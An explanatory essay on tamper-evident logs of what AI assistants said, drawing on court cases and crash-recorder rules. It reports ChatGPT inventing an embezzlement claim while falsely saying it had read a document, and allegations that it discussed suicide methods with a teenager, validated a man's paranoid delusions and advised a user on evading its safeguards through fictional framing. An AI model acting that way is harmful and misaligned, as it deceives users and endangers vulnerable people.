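# Tamper-evident logs of what AI assistants said and did

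## A poisoning without a transcript, and what a log has to prove

An AI assistant is a system, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that answers people in words and may also use tools to act for them, for instance by searching the web or booking a flight. Its log is the stored record of its messages, actions and settings, made as they happen. A log is tamper-evident if someone who checks it can detect later changes, though whoever controls the file may still be able to make them. Such logs are useful when people disagree over what an assistant told somebody. These disagreements can arise without anyone lying, and often nobody has kept a record of what was said.

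*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report in the journal Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases, describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department worried that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape. He had bromism, a poisoning by bromide that was common in the early 20th century, when many over-the-counter medicines contained it. His bromide level was 1,700 mg per litre, against a normal maximum of 7.3. As he recovered over three weeks in hospital, he told the doctors that he had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and had decided to cut chloride out of his diet as a personal experiment. After consulting ChatGPT, he had replaced salt with sodium bromide, bought online, for three months.

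The doctors never saw the conversation. The only evidence of its content is what the man recalled while recovering from psychosis, which the doctors summarized in half a sentence. They wrote that he had read that bromide can replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". The wording doesn't make clear whether ChatGPT gave this caveat, which would have hinted to the man that the swap was not meant for food, or the doctors added it, in which case he may have had no hint.

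Journalists filled the gap in different ways. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* treated the caveat as the doctors' own remark. Gizmodo wrote that the man was apparently told he could "safely" make the swap, a word the doctors had not used. Al-Sibai wrote in *Man Follows ChatGPT's Advice and Poisons Himself* that the man had asked for a good alternative to sodium chloride, but the doctors recorded no such question. A later Live Science column, *Diagnostic dilemma*, said without qualification that the chatbot suggested the swap. Any of these versions may be right, but nobody outside OpenAI can check.

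### Asking again

Without the transcript, the doctors put a similar question to ChatGPT 3.5, asking what chloride can be replaced with. The answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning. ChatGPT also did not ask why they wanted to know, as they presumed a medical professional would. By their account, the question did not mention food, but *Diagnostic dilemma* reports that they asked about ways to remove chloride from the diet, which would make the missing warning much more serious.

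Al-Sibai reports that the news site 404 Media also asked ChatGPT much the same thing. It suggested sodium bromide as a substitute and asked for more context, but gave no warning. *After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide* describes another attempt, in which ChatGPT listed bromide only as a replacement for chlorine-based cleaning or disinfecting agents. Bromide came up every time, but the stated purpose and the request for context, which matter most to a dispute, varied.

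A repeat cannot recover the original answer for several reasons, one of which is the model version. The doctors could tell from the timeline only that the man had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, and they tested 3.5. Answers can differ in substance between versions. When a reporter for The Washington Post's *Doctor warns ChatGPT's medical advice swings from 'perfect 10' to 'scary'* asked a newer ChatGPT an earlier user's question about fainting, the answer now sent the person straight to the emergency room. Versions can also become unavailable. *Challenges of Auditing* (Pu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT in April 2026, and by early August ChatGPT no longer offered it.

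An assistant composes each answer from the whole conversation so far, and often from stored memories of other conversations and instructions set by the user or the company. A man who had spent an hour discussing diet would have given ChatGPT a different input from a doctor typing a single question. The route to the model also makes a difference. Pu and colleagues put 50 patients' questions to GPT-5.3, three times each, through both the ChatGPT website and the API, the programming interface that researchers normally use. The model asked for more information in 76% of runs on the website and 54% through the API. GPT-5.4 asked more often through the API. The bromism doctors' complaint was about whether the assistant asked a question back, and a tester using the wrong route could get that wrong.

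The last reason is chance. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Even if each draw came out the same way 99 times in 100, a 300-token answer would recur word for word only about 5 times in 100, since 0.99 to the power of 300 is roughly 0.05.

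Operators can switch off the random draw so that the software always takes the most probable token, but on ordinary servers this does not make answers repeatable. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues sent a model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different texts. The most common appeared 78 times, so a guess at the exact wording would have been right less than 8% of the time. The answers varied because a server processes requests in batches, whose size depends on other people's traffic. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds up numbers, and the resulting rounding differences occasionally change which of two almost equally probable tokens the software picks. After the team rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 texts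 were identical. Someone with the model, the full input and the settings might therefore be able to replay an answer, but the doctors had none of these.

The variation may matter less than the word counts suggest. In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026) asked the two models 15 questions about bird flu, 30 times each and then in five rewordings, and measured how close the answers were in meaning. The averages fell between 0.93 and 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. But this measure compares whole answers, so two answers that differ only by a one-sentence warning could score as nearly the same. Pu and colleagues instead counted the diagnoses, tests, treatments and referrals that each answer added to the patient's question. Of all such items in a pair of ChatGPT answers to the same question, about 60 to 65% appeared in both.

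Repeating a question gives evidence of how a model tends to answer it. The doctors' test makes the man's account more believable, because it shows that ChatGPT 3.5 would offer bromide to someone who asked about replacing chloride. It cannot show whether the answer he received mentioned cleaning, or whether he had said that he meant to eat the bromide.

### Five questions in any such dispute

The claim that "the AI told me to" raises five questions: whether the assistant said it, in what context, whether the person saw it, whether they acted because of it, and who is at fault.

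A complete and unaltered log settles what the assistant said. It also settles most of the context if it includes the earlier messages, the instructions and any stored memories. In the bromide case, the order of the messages alone would be informative. If the man had typed "bromide" before ChatGPT did, the story of a chatbot proposing a poison would look quite different. The log would not include context from outside the conversation, such as the websites he was reading that week.

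It is harder to prove that he saw the answer. A log can record that the server sent the text and, if the app reports back, that the text appeared on a screen, but not that anyone read it to the end. A copy of the answer may also differ from what the screen showed. When Pu and colleagues used ChatGPT's copy button on answers from GPT-5.4, the button left out a short preamble that the website had displayed above the final answer. The displayed text averaged 451 words, and the final answer alone averaged 380.

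A log offers circumstantial evidence about whether he acted because of the answer. A follow-up message asking how much sodium bromide to put on food, sent the day before he ordered it, would be strong evidence that he did. The lack of such a message would be weak evidence either way. The blood test proves that he took bromide, and a receipt would prove when he bought it, but neither would show why he took it. He had studied nutrition in college and, by his own account, the plan to eliminate chloride was his.

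People judge fault after the facts are established. When Live Science asked about the case, OpenAI pointed to its terms, which say users should not rely on its output as a sole source of factual information or use its services to diagnose or treat a health condition. The doctors thought it highly unlikely that a medical expert would have mentioned sodium bromide to a patient looking for a salt substitute. A perfect transcript could be consistent with both positions. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* reports on a lawsuit in which a court may have to choose between similar positions. In it, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT talked him out of seeking care.

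### Where copies of a conversation exist

A conversation can leave traces in up to four places. The user's device may hold screenshots, copied text or temporary files. The app shows a history, though this is often just a view of what is stored by the provider, the company that runs the model. The provider's servers usually hold the fullest copy. If the user reached the assistant through another business, such as an airline with a chatbot on its website, that business (the deployer) may keep its own record, which can include instructions to the assistant that the user never saw. The man in the bromide case used ChatGPT directly, so any record would have been on his devices, in his account or with OpenAI.

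Most of the proof a user can produce without the provider's help is weak. Anyone can edit a screenshot. It is even easier to change the text on the page with a web browser's built-in developer tools and then take an unedited screenshot of the false text. A screenshot also shows only what fits on the screen, so it tends to leave out earlier messages.

An exported file, the archive that a provider sends on request, covers more of the history, but the user can alter it in a text editor. Unless the provider has attached something that lets others check the file, people the user shows it to have no way to detect the change. The user can also delete a conversation from the account before requesting the export.

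A share link opens a copy of the conversation on the provider's own site, so the user cannot simply retype the assistant's words. But a user can ask the same thing a dozen times with different wording and share only the conversation that gave the answer they wanted. The shared page may omit the user's standing instructions or the memories that shaped the answer, and it may disappear if the user or the provider removes it.

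The provider's copy avoids most of these defects, but in a dispute over harmful advice the provider is likely to be the defendant, and the other side would then have to trust the defendant's own record.

### Four properties that people confuse

A record has integrity if it has not changed since it was written. It has completeness if nothing that happened is missing from it. Truth of content means that its claims about the world are correct. Authorship means that its words come from the person or system it attributes them to.

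A record can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose the man had saved a note on his phone reading "ChatGPT: bromide is a safe replacement for chloride in food", and an examiner could establish that the note had not changed since that day. The note would have integrity, but it would be incomplete if the man had first asked about cleaning a hot tub and left that message out. Its content would also be false, since bromide is not safe to eat in place of salt. And ChatGPT might not be the author if the man had typed the line from memory and changed the wording slightly.

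A log of an assistant needs integrity, completeness and authorship, but the statements it records don't have to be true. An accurate log of terrible advice is a good log, and a provider that corrected the advice in it afterwards would be destroying evidence. The standard cryptographic tools handle some of the three required properties much better than others.

### Hashes and digital signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. The widely used SHA-256 function takes a text of any length and returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, and the slightest change gives an unrelated one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Its designers meant to make it impractical to construct a second text with the same hash as a given one. To use a hash as evidence, someone computes it when the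 conversation takes place and stores it where people who might want to edit the text can't reach it. Otherwise, they could edit the text and replace the stored hash with a new one. Anyone who later receives the text can compute its hash again and compare it with the stored one. A mismatch means the text has changed, while a match shows that it has had integrity since the first computation, though it could have been altered before then. Linking hashes in chains or trees makes it harder to hide that one has been replaced, as the account of a system that seals conversations explains later.

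A digital signature adds to a hash a way to identify the signer. The signer holds a pair of mathematically linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. To sign a text, the signer's software computes its hash and combines it with the secret key to produce the signature. Anyone with the text, the signature and the public key can then run a check that succeeds only if the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text. If OpenAI had signed each answer as ChatGPT produced it, the man could have given his doctors an exported conversation, and they could have verified the answer without trusting him or calling the company. They could not have learned from a signature on one answer what else he had asked. A signature also doesn't prove that a model composed the words, because an employee or intruder with access to the key can sign anything. If a provider signs a transcript only when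 a lawyer asks for it, the signature covers the text as it stands that day and doesn't show whether anyone changed it in the months before.

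## Lawsuits about what a chatbot said

The bromide case never went to court, but five other disputes reached a court or tribunal. The parties in those disputes argued less about whether the chatbot's words were genuine than about how much of the conversation anyone should see and how the words affected the reader. The first two ended in decisions on liability. In the other three, the accounts of what ChatGPT said come from complaints, company filings and news reports, and remain allegations.

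### An airline that accepted the screenshot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offered reduced fares to people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. Moffatt asked the website's chatbot about these fares. It answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, and Moffatt kept a screenshot. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for the discount on 17 November. Air Canada refused to pay, and another page on its website excluded requests made after the journey.

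The dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. The tribunal ruled mostly for the passenger (Rivers, 2024).

Moffatt submitted a screenshot of the chatbot's words, and Air Canada did not dispute them. Moffatt had emailed the screenshot to the airline in February 2023. Three days later, a representative replied that the chatbot had provided "misleading words" and that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. After that reply, nobody needed to examine the screenshot. If the airline had denied the wording, the tribunal would have had Moffatt's screenshot and a chatbot that might have changed since. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and with less than C$1,000 at stake, neither side was likely to hire an expert.

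Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false or misleading information that costs them money. It required proof that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that the statement was misleading, that the airline made it carelessly, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance led to a loss. The screenshot proved only that the statement was misleading.

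Reliance means acting on a statement because one believes it. Causation means that the harm would not have happened without the alleged wrong. Rivers used evidence from outside the chat to find both. Moffatt told the tribunal that a last-minute trip at full fare would have been out of the question. Rivers accepted this because it was consistent with how Moffatt had looked into bereavement fares before booking and then pursued the refund for months.

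Air Canada argued that the customer could have found the correct rule by following a link in the chatbot's reply. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. The airline also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the website.

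The airline relied on the terms of its tariff but did not give the tribunal a copy, so that defence failed. It also offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been. Moffatt's figure, about C$380 each way, came from a phone call with an Air Canada agent. Rivers accepted it after drawing an adverse inference, which means assuming that a party held back evidence because it would not help that party's case. The airline had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

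The tribunal may accept evidence that a court would exclude, so Moffatt did not have to meet the rules on digital records that a later section describes.

### A log that helped the company that kept it

Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated American radio shows about gun rights. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, a friend who edits a gun news site, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had just filed against the attorney general of Washington state. ChatGPT answered with a fabricated claim that the foundation was suing Walters for embezzling its money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

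OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) cites the company's own log of the conversation row by row. OpenAI did not deny that its chatbot gave the answer Walters was suing over, so the argument was about the messages around it.

By OpenAI's account, Riehl first pasted parts of the real complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then closed that conversation, started a new one, and gave only a link to the complaint. One second later, ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not read documents. When Riehl sent the link again with no other text, ChatGPT apologized, claimed to have reviewed the document, and described embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer. Riehl sent the link a third time and asked whether ChatGPT could read it. It answered yes and named Walters. Later it said its knowledge ended in September 2021, long before the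 lawsuit. Near the end of the log, Riehl told ChatGPT that its answer was completely false.

A person who saw only the row that names Walters would read a plain accusation. The earlier rows make it look like guesswork by a system that had just replied that it couldn't open the file. The first conversation also shows that Riehl already had a correct summary, which a log of the second conversation alone would have left out.

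On 19 May 2025 Judge Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, a decision without a trial. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the judge's reasons at length. A statement is defamatory only if readers could take it as fact about the person, and Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken ChatGPT's answer that way. A commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank, quotes the judge's point that ChatGPT had warned Riehl it could not open the link. Cason also held that the answer had no defamatory meaning because Riehl did not believe it.

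The claim failed on two further grounds. Walters had no evidence that OpenAI had been careless by the standards of its profession, let alone that it knew the answer was false or recklessly ignored the risk. He had also conceded that he suffered no harm. Tedone (2026) points out in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that each of the three grounds was enough to defeat the claim.

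Much of the winning evidence came from outside the log of messages. OpenAI used screenshots of the session to prove that a line under the text box warned users that ChatGPT might produce inaccurate information about people, and a sworn statement to prove that Riehl had agreed to the company's terms. The evidence that Riehl disbelieved the answer came mainly from his own testimony. Before he called the answer false, he had asked for the paragraph about Walters and for news reports of the case, and those messages could have come from someone testing the chatbot or from a journalist pursuing a story.

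OpenAI's lawyers acknowledged in a footnote that, according to Riehl's testimony, he suspected at one point that ChatGPT had found some other lawsuit against Walters in files that were not public. He searched online for embezzlement accusations and looked up the case number ChatGPT had given, which belonged to an unrelated case. According to Goldman's summary, he knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was invented. He may have half believed it for part of that time, but the log doesn't show for how long.

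The same brief gives a small example of why a court needs the log itself. The lawyers describe Riehl asking for the paragraph about Walters, rechecking the real complaint, and asking again. But they cite the same rows for both requests, so a reader cannot tell whether he asked once or twice.

The next day Riehl and Walters each retyped the original prompts word for word, and neither got the false accusation. OpenAI's lawyers used this to portray the error as a momentary misstep. ChatGPT's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so two failed attempts are weak evidence of how often it would have made the mistake. Riehl had emailed screenshots to the head of the foundation on the day of the original chat, and OpenAI had its log. Without either record, the failed attempts would probably have made it look as if Riehl had made up the accusation himself.

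### Excerpts against the full history

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* quotes many of his chats, some with the time to the minute. His parents allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him, encouraged him to keep his thoughts from his family, and offered to draft a suicide note.

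OpenAI replied in November, in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), that the complaint used "selective portions" of the chats that needed more context. It did not claim there that the family had misquoted them. It gave the transcripts to the court under seal, so the public could not read them. In December it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed, so the parents also seem willing to let people read more than they had quoted.

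Selective quotation can matter even within a sentence or two. In one of the most serious quotations, Adam writes that he wants to leave a sign of his plan so that someone will find it and try to stop him, and ChatGPT asks him not to leave it. The complaint has an ellipsis in the middle of ChatGPT's reply. The missing words may be unimportant, but a reader would need the transcript to know.

The two sides also cite different counts. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal (2025). They argued that a full reading of the chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death. According to the family's figures, reported by Fortune (2025), Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content.

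All of these numbers could be right. A message urging someone to call a crisis line may use the word "suicide" several times, so some of the 1,275 mentions may come from the messages OpenAI counts in its defence. The total of 100 doesn't show when the referrals came, and a hundred in the winter with none in the last week would look very different from one every day until the end. It also matters whether ChatGPT gave a phone number and then carried on with the same discussion. A complete log would let both sides check the timing and order of the messages, though they would still have to agree on what counts as directing someone to help.

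OpenAI also relies on what Adam wrote. It says he told ChatGPT that he had experienced recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that he had repeatedly reached out to people who ignored him. A genuine log would prove that he typed this, but the court would need other evidence to decide whether people ignored him.

Some of the family's case depends on records that a user never sees. The family alleges that in May 2024 OpenAI dropped a rule that ChatGPT should refuse to discuss self-harm, and instructed it to stay in such conversations. They also allege that OpenAI loosened its rules again in February 2025, and that Adam's use, a few dozen chats a day in January, then grew to more than 300 a day by April. To test this, a court would need to know which instructions and model version produced each answer. Even with that information, the timing alone would not show whether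 the new rules drew Adam in or whether he was getting worse and would have written more to any assistant.

The Raine case has moved slowly since then. At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health to be coordinated so that one court could handle their shared evidence and legal issues, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The order, Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists the Raine case. In August, the judge now in charge approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

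### Chats known from the user's own videos

Another of the coordinated cases concerns the killing of Suzanne Adams. Police said that her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed her and then himself at their Connecticut home in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had strengthened his delusions and turned them against her.

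The estate did not have Soelberg's full conversations with ChatGPT, but he had published some of them. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that his YouTube profile includes several hours of video in which he scrolls through his chats. In those chats, ChatGPT assures him that he is not mentally ill and agrees that people are conspiring against him. When the estate sued, OpenAI issued a statement of sympathy that did not address the merits of the allegations.

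A video of someone scrolling through a conversation shows more of it than a screenshot does, but still only the parts that person chose to film. The man who made this video believed what he was reading and wanted others to see it, so he had little reason to film an answer that contradicted him.

This matters for one of the estate's strongest claims, that ChatGPT never suggested he see a mental health professional. Proving that claim requires the whole conversation, because even hours of video can't rule out a suggestion made off camera. OpenAI's count in the Raine case shows how a company might respond to such a claim once it opens the full history.

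The unpublished chats could also contain evidence that would help the estate. Collins and colleagues note that the public chats contain no specific conversation about Soelberg killing himself or his mother. The estate alleges that OpenAI has declined to hand over the rest. If that is right, the estate has to describe the conversations from what Soelberg chose to publish, while OpenAI can read all of them.

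According to the estate, Adams never used ChatGPT, so she had no account for her heirs to export data from. She also didn't know about the conversation, so she couldn't have kept a screenshot of it.

### The order to unseal the Tumbler Ridge chats

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Victims, their families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI in California for negligence. OpenAI says that it banned her account in June 2025 and that she then opened another. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized to the town because the company had not told the police about the banned account.

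The public first read about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations in the press. In September 2026, Mother Jones described chats in which ChatGPT allegedly told her how to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) noted that the Mother Jones article did not describe its sources. A second article in November quoted several people without naming them. Readers could not check the quotations or see what came before them.

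OpenAI and Altman asked the court to keep the logs sealed. On 3 December, US District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused and set their release for 8 December, The Canadian Press reported in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Corley found that the defendants had not shown compelling reasons for secrecy, and that sealing everything made little sense when media coverage had already revealed much of it. The release will exclude conversations about weapons and explosives, and the parties have 14 days to meet about a narrow proposal for filing those under seal.

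One of OpenAI's arguments could have affected many other cases. It relied on the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 US law that restricts when companies may disclose their users' electronic communications. If the Act covered ChatGPT, OpenAI might be able to use it to refuse other requests for a user's conversations, such as one from the estate of someone the user harmed. Corley found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT, but did not rule that it can never apply, so another company, or OpenAI with a better argument, could try again.

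OpenAI also cited British Columbia's privacy law and the continuing police investigation. The judge noted that the police had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also contesting a demand from the province's privacy commissioner for documents about the shooting.

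The plaintiffs also wanted to redact some material, including possible sexual content involving a minor. Corley refused that redaction because a central issue in the cases is how ChatGPT responded to someone who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems.

Once the logs are released, readers will be able to compare them with what Mother Jones printed. Because the court is withholding some conversations, they will have little way to check whether the release is otherwise complete. The second account also creates a difficulty for the plaintiffs, since a search of one account would miss what she wrote in the other, and OpenAI is best placed to know whether it has found all her accounts.

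### What an exact transcript leaves open

Even if the parties in all five disputes had a complete transcript that everyone accepted as genuine, they would still disagree about reliance and causation. A transcript doesn't record what a person believed but didn't say, or what would have happened if the chatbot had answered differently.

A passenger who bought a full-fare ticket at noon and asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares at one o'clock could not have relied on the answer when buying, even if the chat matched Moffatt's word for word. The airline's booking system would show the time of purchase. A harder case is a passenger who asked before buying but would have flown at any price. The wrong answer could still have cost that passenger money, because a correct one would have prompted them to claim the reduced fare before flying. To decide, a tribunal has to compare what happened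 with what would have happened after an accurate answer.

A reader's circumstances can change the outcome of a case. Moffatt and Riehl both had easy access to the correct information. But Riehl had read a press release about the lawsuit, had the complaint itself, and knew Walters well enough to see that the accusation could not be right. Moffatt had no such knowledge, and an airline's website is a reasonable place to learn its rules. The same mistake can therefore mislead one reader and not another, and a log of the assistant's words will look the same for both.

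The plaintiffs in the Raine and Adams cases argue that the product was defective and that its design led to a death, so their claims depend less on whether someone trusted a particular fact. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports an allegation that OpenAI blocks users who seek copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm. To decide whether that choice mattered, a court would have to ask what Adam Raine would have done if ChatGPT had ended the conversation. He might have turned to his family, to a different chatbot or to nobody. Experts can offer opinions and earlier messages may give hints, but there is no record of what he would have done, because ChatGPT didn't end the conversation.

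His history of suicidal thoughts can support either side. OpenAI treats it as evidence that he was in danger before he used ChatGPT. His parents can reply that a product used by millions of teenagers will reach some who are already in danger, which is why its design matters. A court could accept both points and still have to decide how much ChatGPT contributed, because the law doesn't generally require a defendant to be the only cause of a death.

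When a user harms someone else, there are more steps between the words and the harm. In Tumbler Ridge, a warning to the police could have saved lives only if they had acted on it and stopped her. The chat logs can show what OpenAI could have known by June 2025, but not what officers would have done with a report. Courts also ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm and had a duty to prevent it. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A transcript is better evidence of whether the harm was foreseeable than of whether the company had a duty, which is mainly a question of law.

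### Who holds the only copy

Moffatt's screenshot was the only record of the chatbot's answer that the tribunal mentioned. A user in that position depends on having saved the answer before any dispute began, and on the company being candid about it. Air Canada could have claimed the screenshot was fake. Moffatt would then have had to argue that the airline should produce its own log and that, if it did not, the tribunal should draw an adverse inference, as Rivers did over the fare. That argument is weaker if the company kept no log.

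OpenAI has the advantage in the Adams case. The estate must persuade a court to make OpenAI hand over the conversations while having only a partial idea of what they contain, and it needs OpenAI to have kept them. The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, which a later section covers, led to a separate dispute over how long providers keep conversations and whether a court can make them keep more.

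The Walters case had the fewest problems of this kind because there were two copies of the conversation, Riehl's screenshots and OpenAI's log. Riehl and OpenAI had different enough interests that neither could safely have changed the wording. The Adams estate has a second copy of only part of the record, in Soelberg's videos. If OpenAI produces the full history, the estate can compare it with the videos and would notice if a message on screen were missing from the file, but it has no such check on the conversations he did not film.

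## The US rule on crash recorders in cars

The parties in the chatbot lawsuits had to work with whatever a user or a company happened to have kept. People who investigate car crashes usually have a more predictable record. Almost every new car in the US has an event data recorder (EDR), which saves a few seconds of data around a crash. A federal regulation, Part 563 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out what the EDR must save. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued the regulation in 2006 and has revised it several times.

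Part 563 applies to cars and other light vehicles built since September 2012 whose makers chose to install a recorder, but it doesn't require one. When NHTSA wrote the rule, about 64% of new vehicles already had recorders, according to its *Event Data Recorders* (2006). Some saved only acceleration, while others also saved braking and steering. NHTSA saw more benefit in making the data uniform than in requiring recorders, and it kept the list of required data short so that costs would not discourage makers from installing them. It proposed a mandate in 2012 but withdrew it in 2019 because nearly every maker was installing recorders anyway. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) estimates that 99.5% of light vehicles from model year 2021 had a recorder that met the rule.

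### What makes the recorder save data

The recorder is often part of the module that controls the air bags. While the car is running, it keeps the latest few seconds of data in temporary memory, continuously overwriting older data. In a crash, it copies those seconds into permanent memory, using power stored in capacitors in case the car's battery has failed.

The Code of Federal Regulations defines the trigger as a change in speed of at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. This is an average deceleration of about 1.5 g, more than an ordinary car's brakes can produce. The recorder must also save data if an air bag or other non-resettable restraint deploys, even at a smaller change in speed.

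A near miss therefore leaves no record. A member of the public told NHTSA that a collision with a pedestrian may not leave one either, because a person is too light to slow a car that much. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety suggested that automatic emergency braking should also trigger a recording. NHTSA replied that changes to the trigger were outside the scope of its 2024 revision.

After a crash that fires a frontal air bag, the recorder must lock the data against overwriting. For milder crashes, it must keep up to two events. If the memory is full, the maker can choose whether the recorder replaces an old event or does not record the new one.

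### What the recorder must save

Part 563 lists 15 required items. The table shows six of them, with the longer recording periods that makers must phase in from September 2028.

| Item | Period | Samples | Required accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 20 seconds before the crash | 10 per second | ±1 km/h |
| Accelerator pedal or throttle, as a percentage | 20 seconds before | 10 per second | ±5% |
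| Brake pedal, on or off | 20 seconds before | 10 per second | None given |
| Driver's seat belt, on or off | 1 second before | One | None given |
| Change in velocity, forwards or backwards | Up to about 0.25 seconds after the crash begins | 100 per second | ±10% |
| Time until the driver's air bag fires | During the crash | One | ±2 milliseconds |

Another 30 items, such as steering and the passenger's seat belt, are mostly optional, but a maker that saves them must generally use the prescribed format. This lets makers add data without each inventing its own units.

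The rule's definition of recorder data excludes audio and video. The recorder can show that a car entered a junction at 60 km/h without braking, but an investigator needs other evidence to find out whether the light was red.

The numbers also have limits that are easy to miss. A speed labelled as one second before the crash may come from any time in the 1.1 seconds before it. At 100 km/h, a car travels 28 metres in a second. The recorder doesn't synchronize the items with each other, so the data may not show whether the driver braked before or after the car began to slow.

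Two items in the record show when it should not be trusted. One records whether the recorder finished writing the file, and the other records when a sensor reading first went out of range. NHTSA required the second item after a dispute over sensors that briefly reach their maximum reading in violent crashes. Manufacturers told the agency that this happened even in official crash tests, according to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2011). NHTSA did not require sensors with a wider range, which might have worked less well for air bags.

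### Crash tests, notice and the reading tool

The recorder must survive the front and side crash tests that the vehicle has to pass under other safety standards, and its data must be readable for at least 10 days afterwards. The accelerator and brake data are exempt because testers crash the cars with the engine off. As a result, the tests don't directly check two of the items most likely to matter in a dispute over what the driver did.

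The owner's manual must contain a set statement that the vehicle has a recorder. The statement says that the recorder saves nothing in normal driving and does not store names or locations, but that others, such as the police, could combine its data with personal details from an investigation.

The maker must also ensure that a tool for reading the recorder is on sale within 90 days of the vehicle's first sale. NHTSA had originally proposed making companies publish enough technical information for others to build their own readers. Under the final rule, a crash investigator can buy a reader but may have to trust the maker, or a company it has licensed, to translate the data correctly. Most makers rely on the German supplier Bosch. Its tool supports 22 manufacturers and 55 brands worldwide, according to a count by SAE International, an engineering standards body, cited in NHTSA's *Event Data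 Recorders* (2025).

### From 5 seconds to 20

The original rule required 5 seconds of data before a crash, at two samples a second. In December 2024, NHTSA raised this to 20 seconds at ten samples a second for seven items: the speed, accelerator and brake data, plus four optional items that include steering.

Under the old rule, a recorder saved 5 seconds × 2 samples per second + 1 at the start = 11 samples of each item. Under the new one, it saves 20 × 10 + 1 = 201, about 18 times as many. The total grows from 33 samples to 603 for the three required items, and from 77 to 1,407 for all seven. NHTSA counts one byte per sample, so a recorder that saves all seven needs 1,330 more bytes per crash. This increases the full record of a typical crash from about 929 bytes to roughly 2,260, about the size of 400 words of plain text.

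Congress had told the agency in 2015 to study how many seconds of data investigators need. Researchers at Virginia Tech first looked at real crashes and found that a 5-second recording often missed the start of the driver's attempt to avoid the collision. It missed the start of steering in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of intersection crashes and 88% of crashes in which a car left the road.

The researchers then used data that cars had recorded during everyday driving. To cover 90% of cases, a recorder would need about 6 seconds of data for cars that drifted out of their lane, 12.3 seconds for rear-end situations, and 16 to 18.6 seconds for intersections, depending on the number of lanes. The case for 20 seconds therefore depends heavily on intersections, where the extra data can show whether a driver stopped, slowed or drove straight through.

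The higher sampling rate also helps capture brief actions that a recorder taking two samples a second can miss, such as a driver pressing and releasing the brake between samples.

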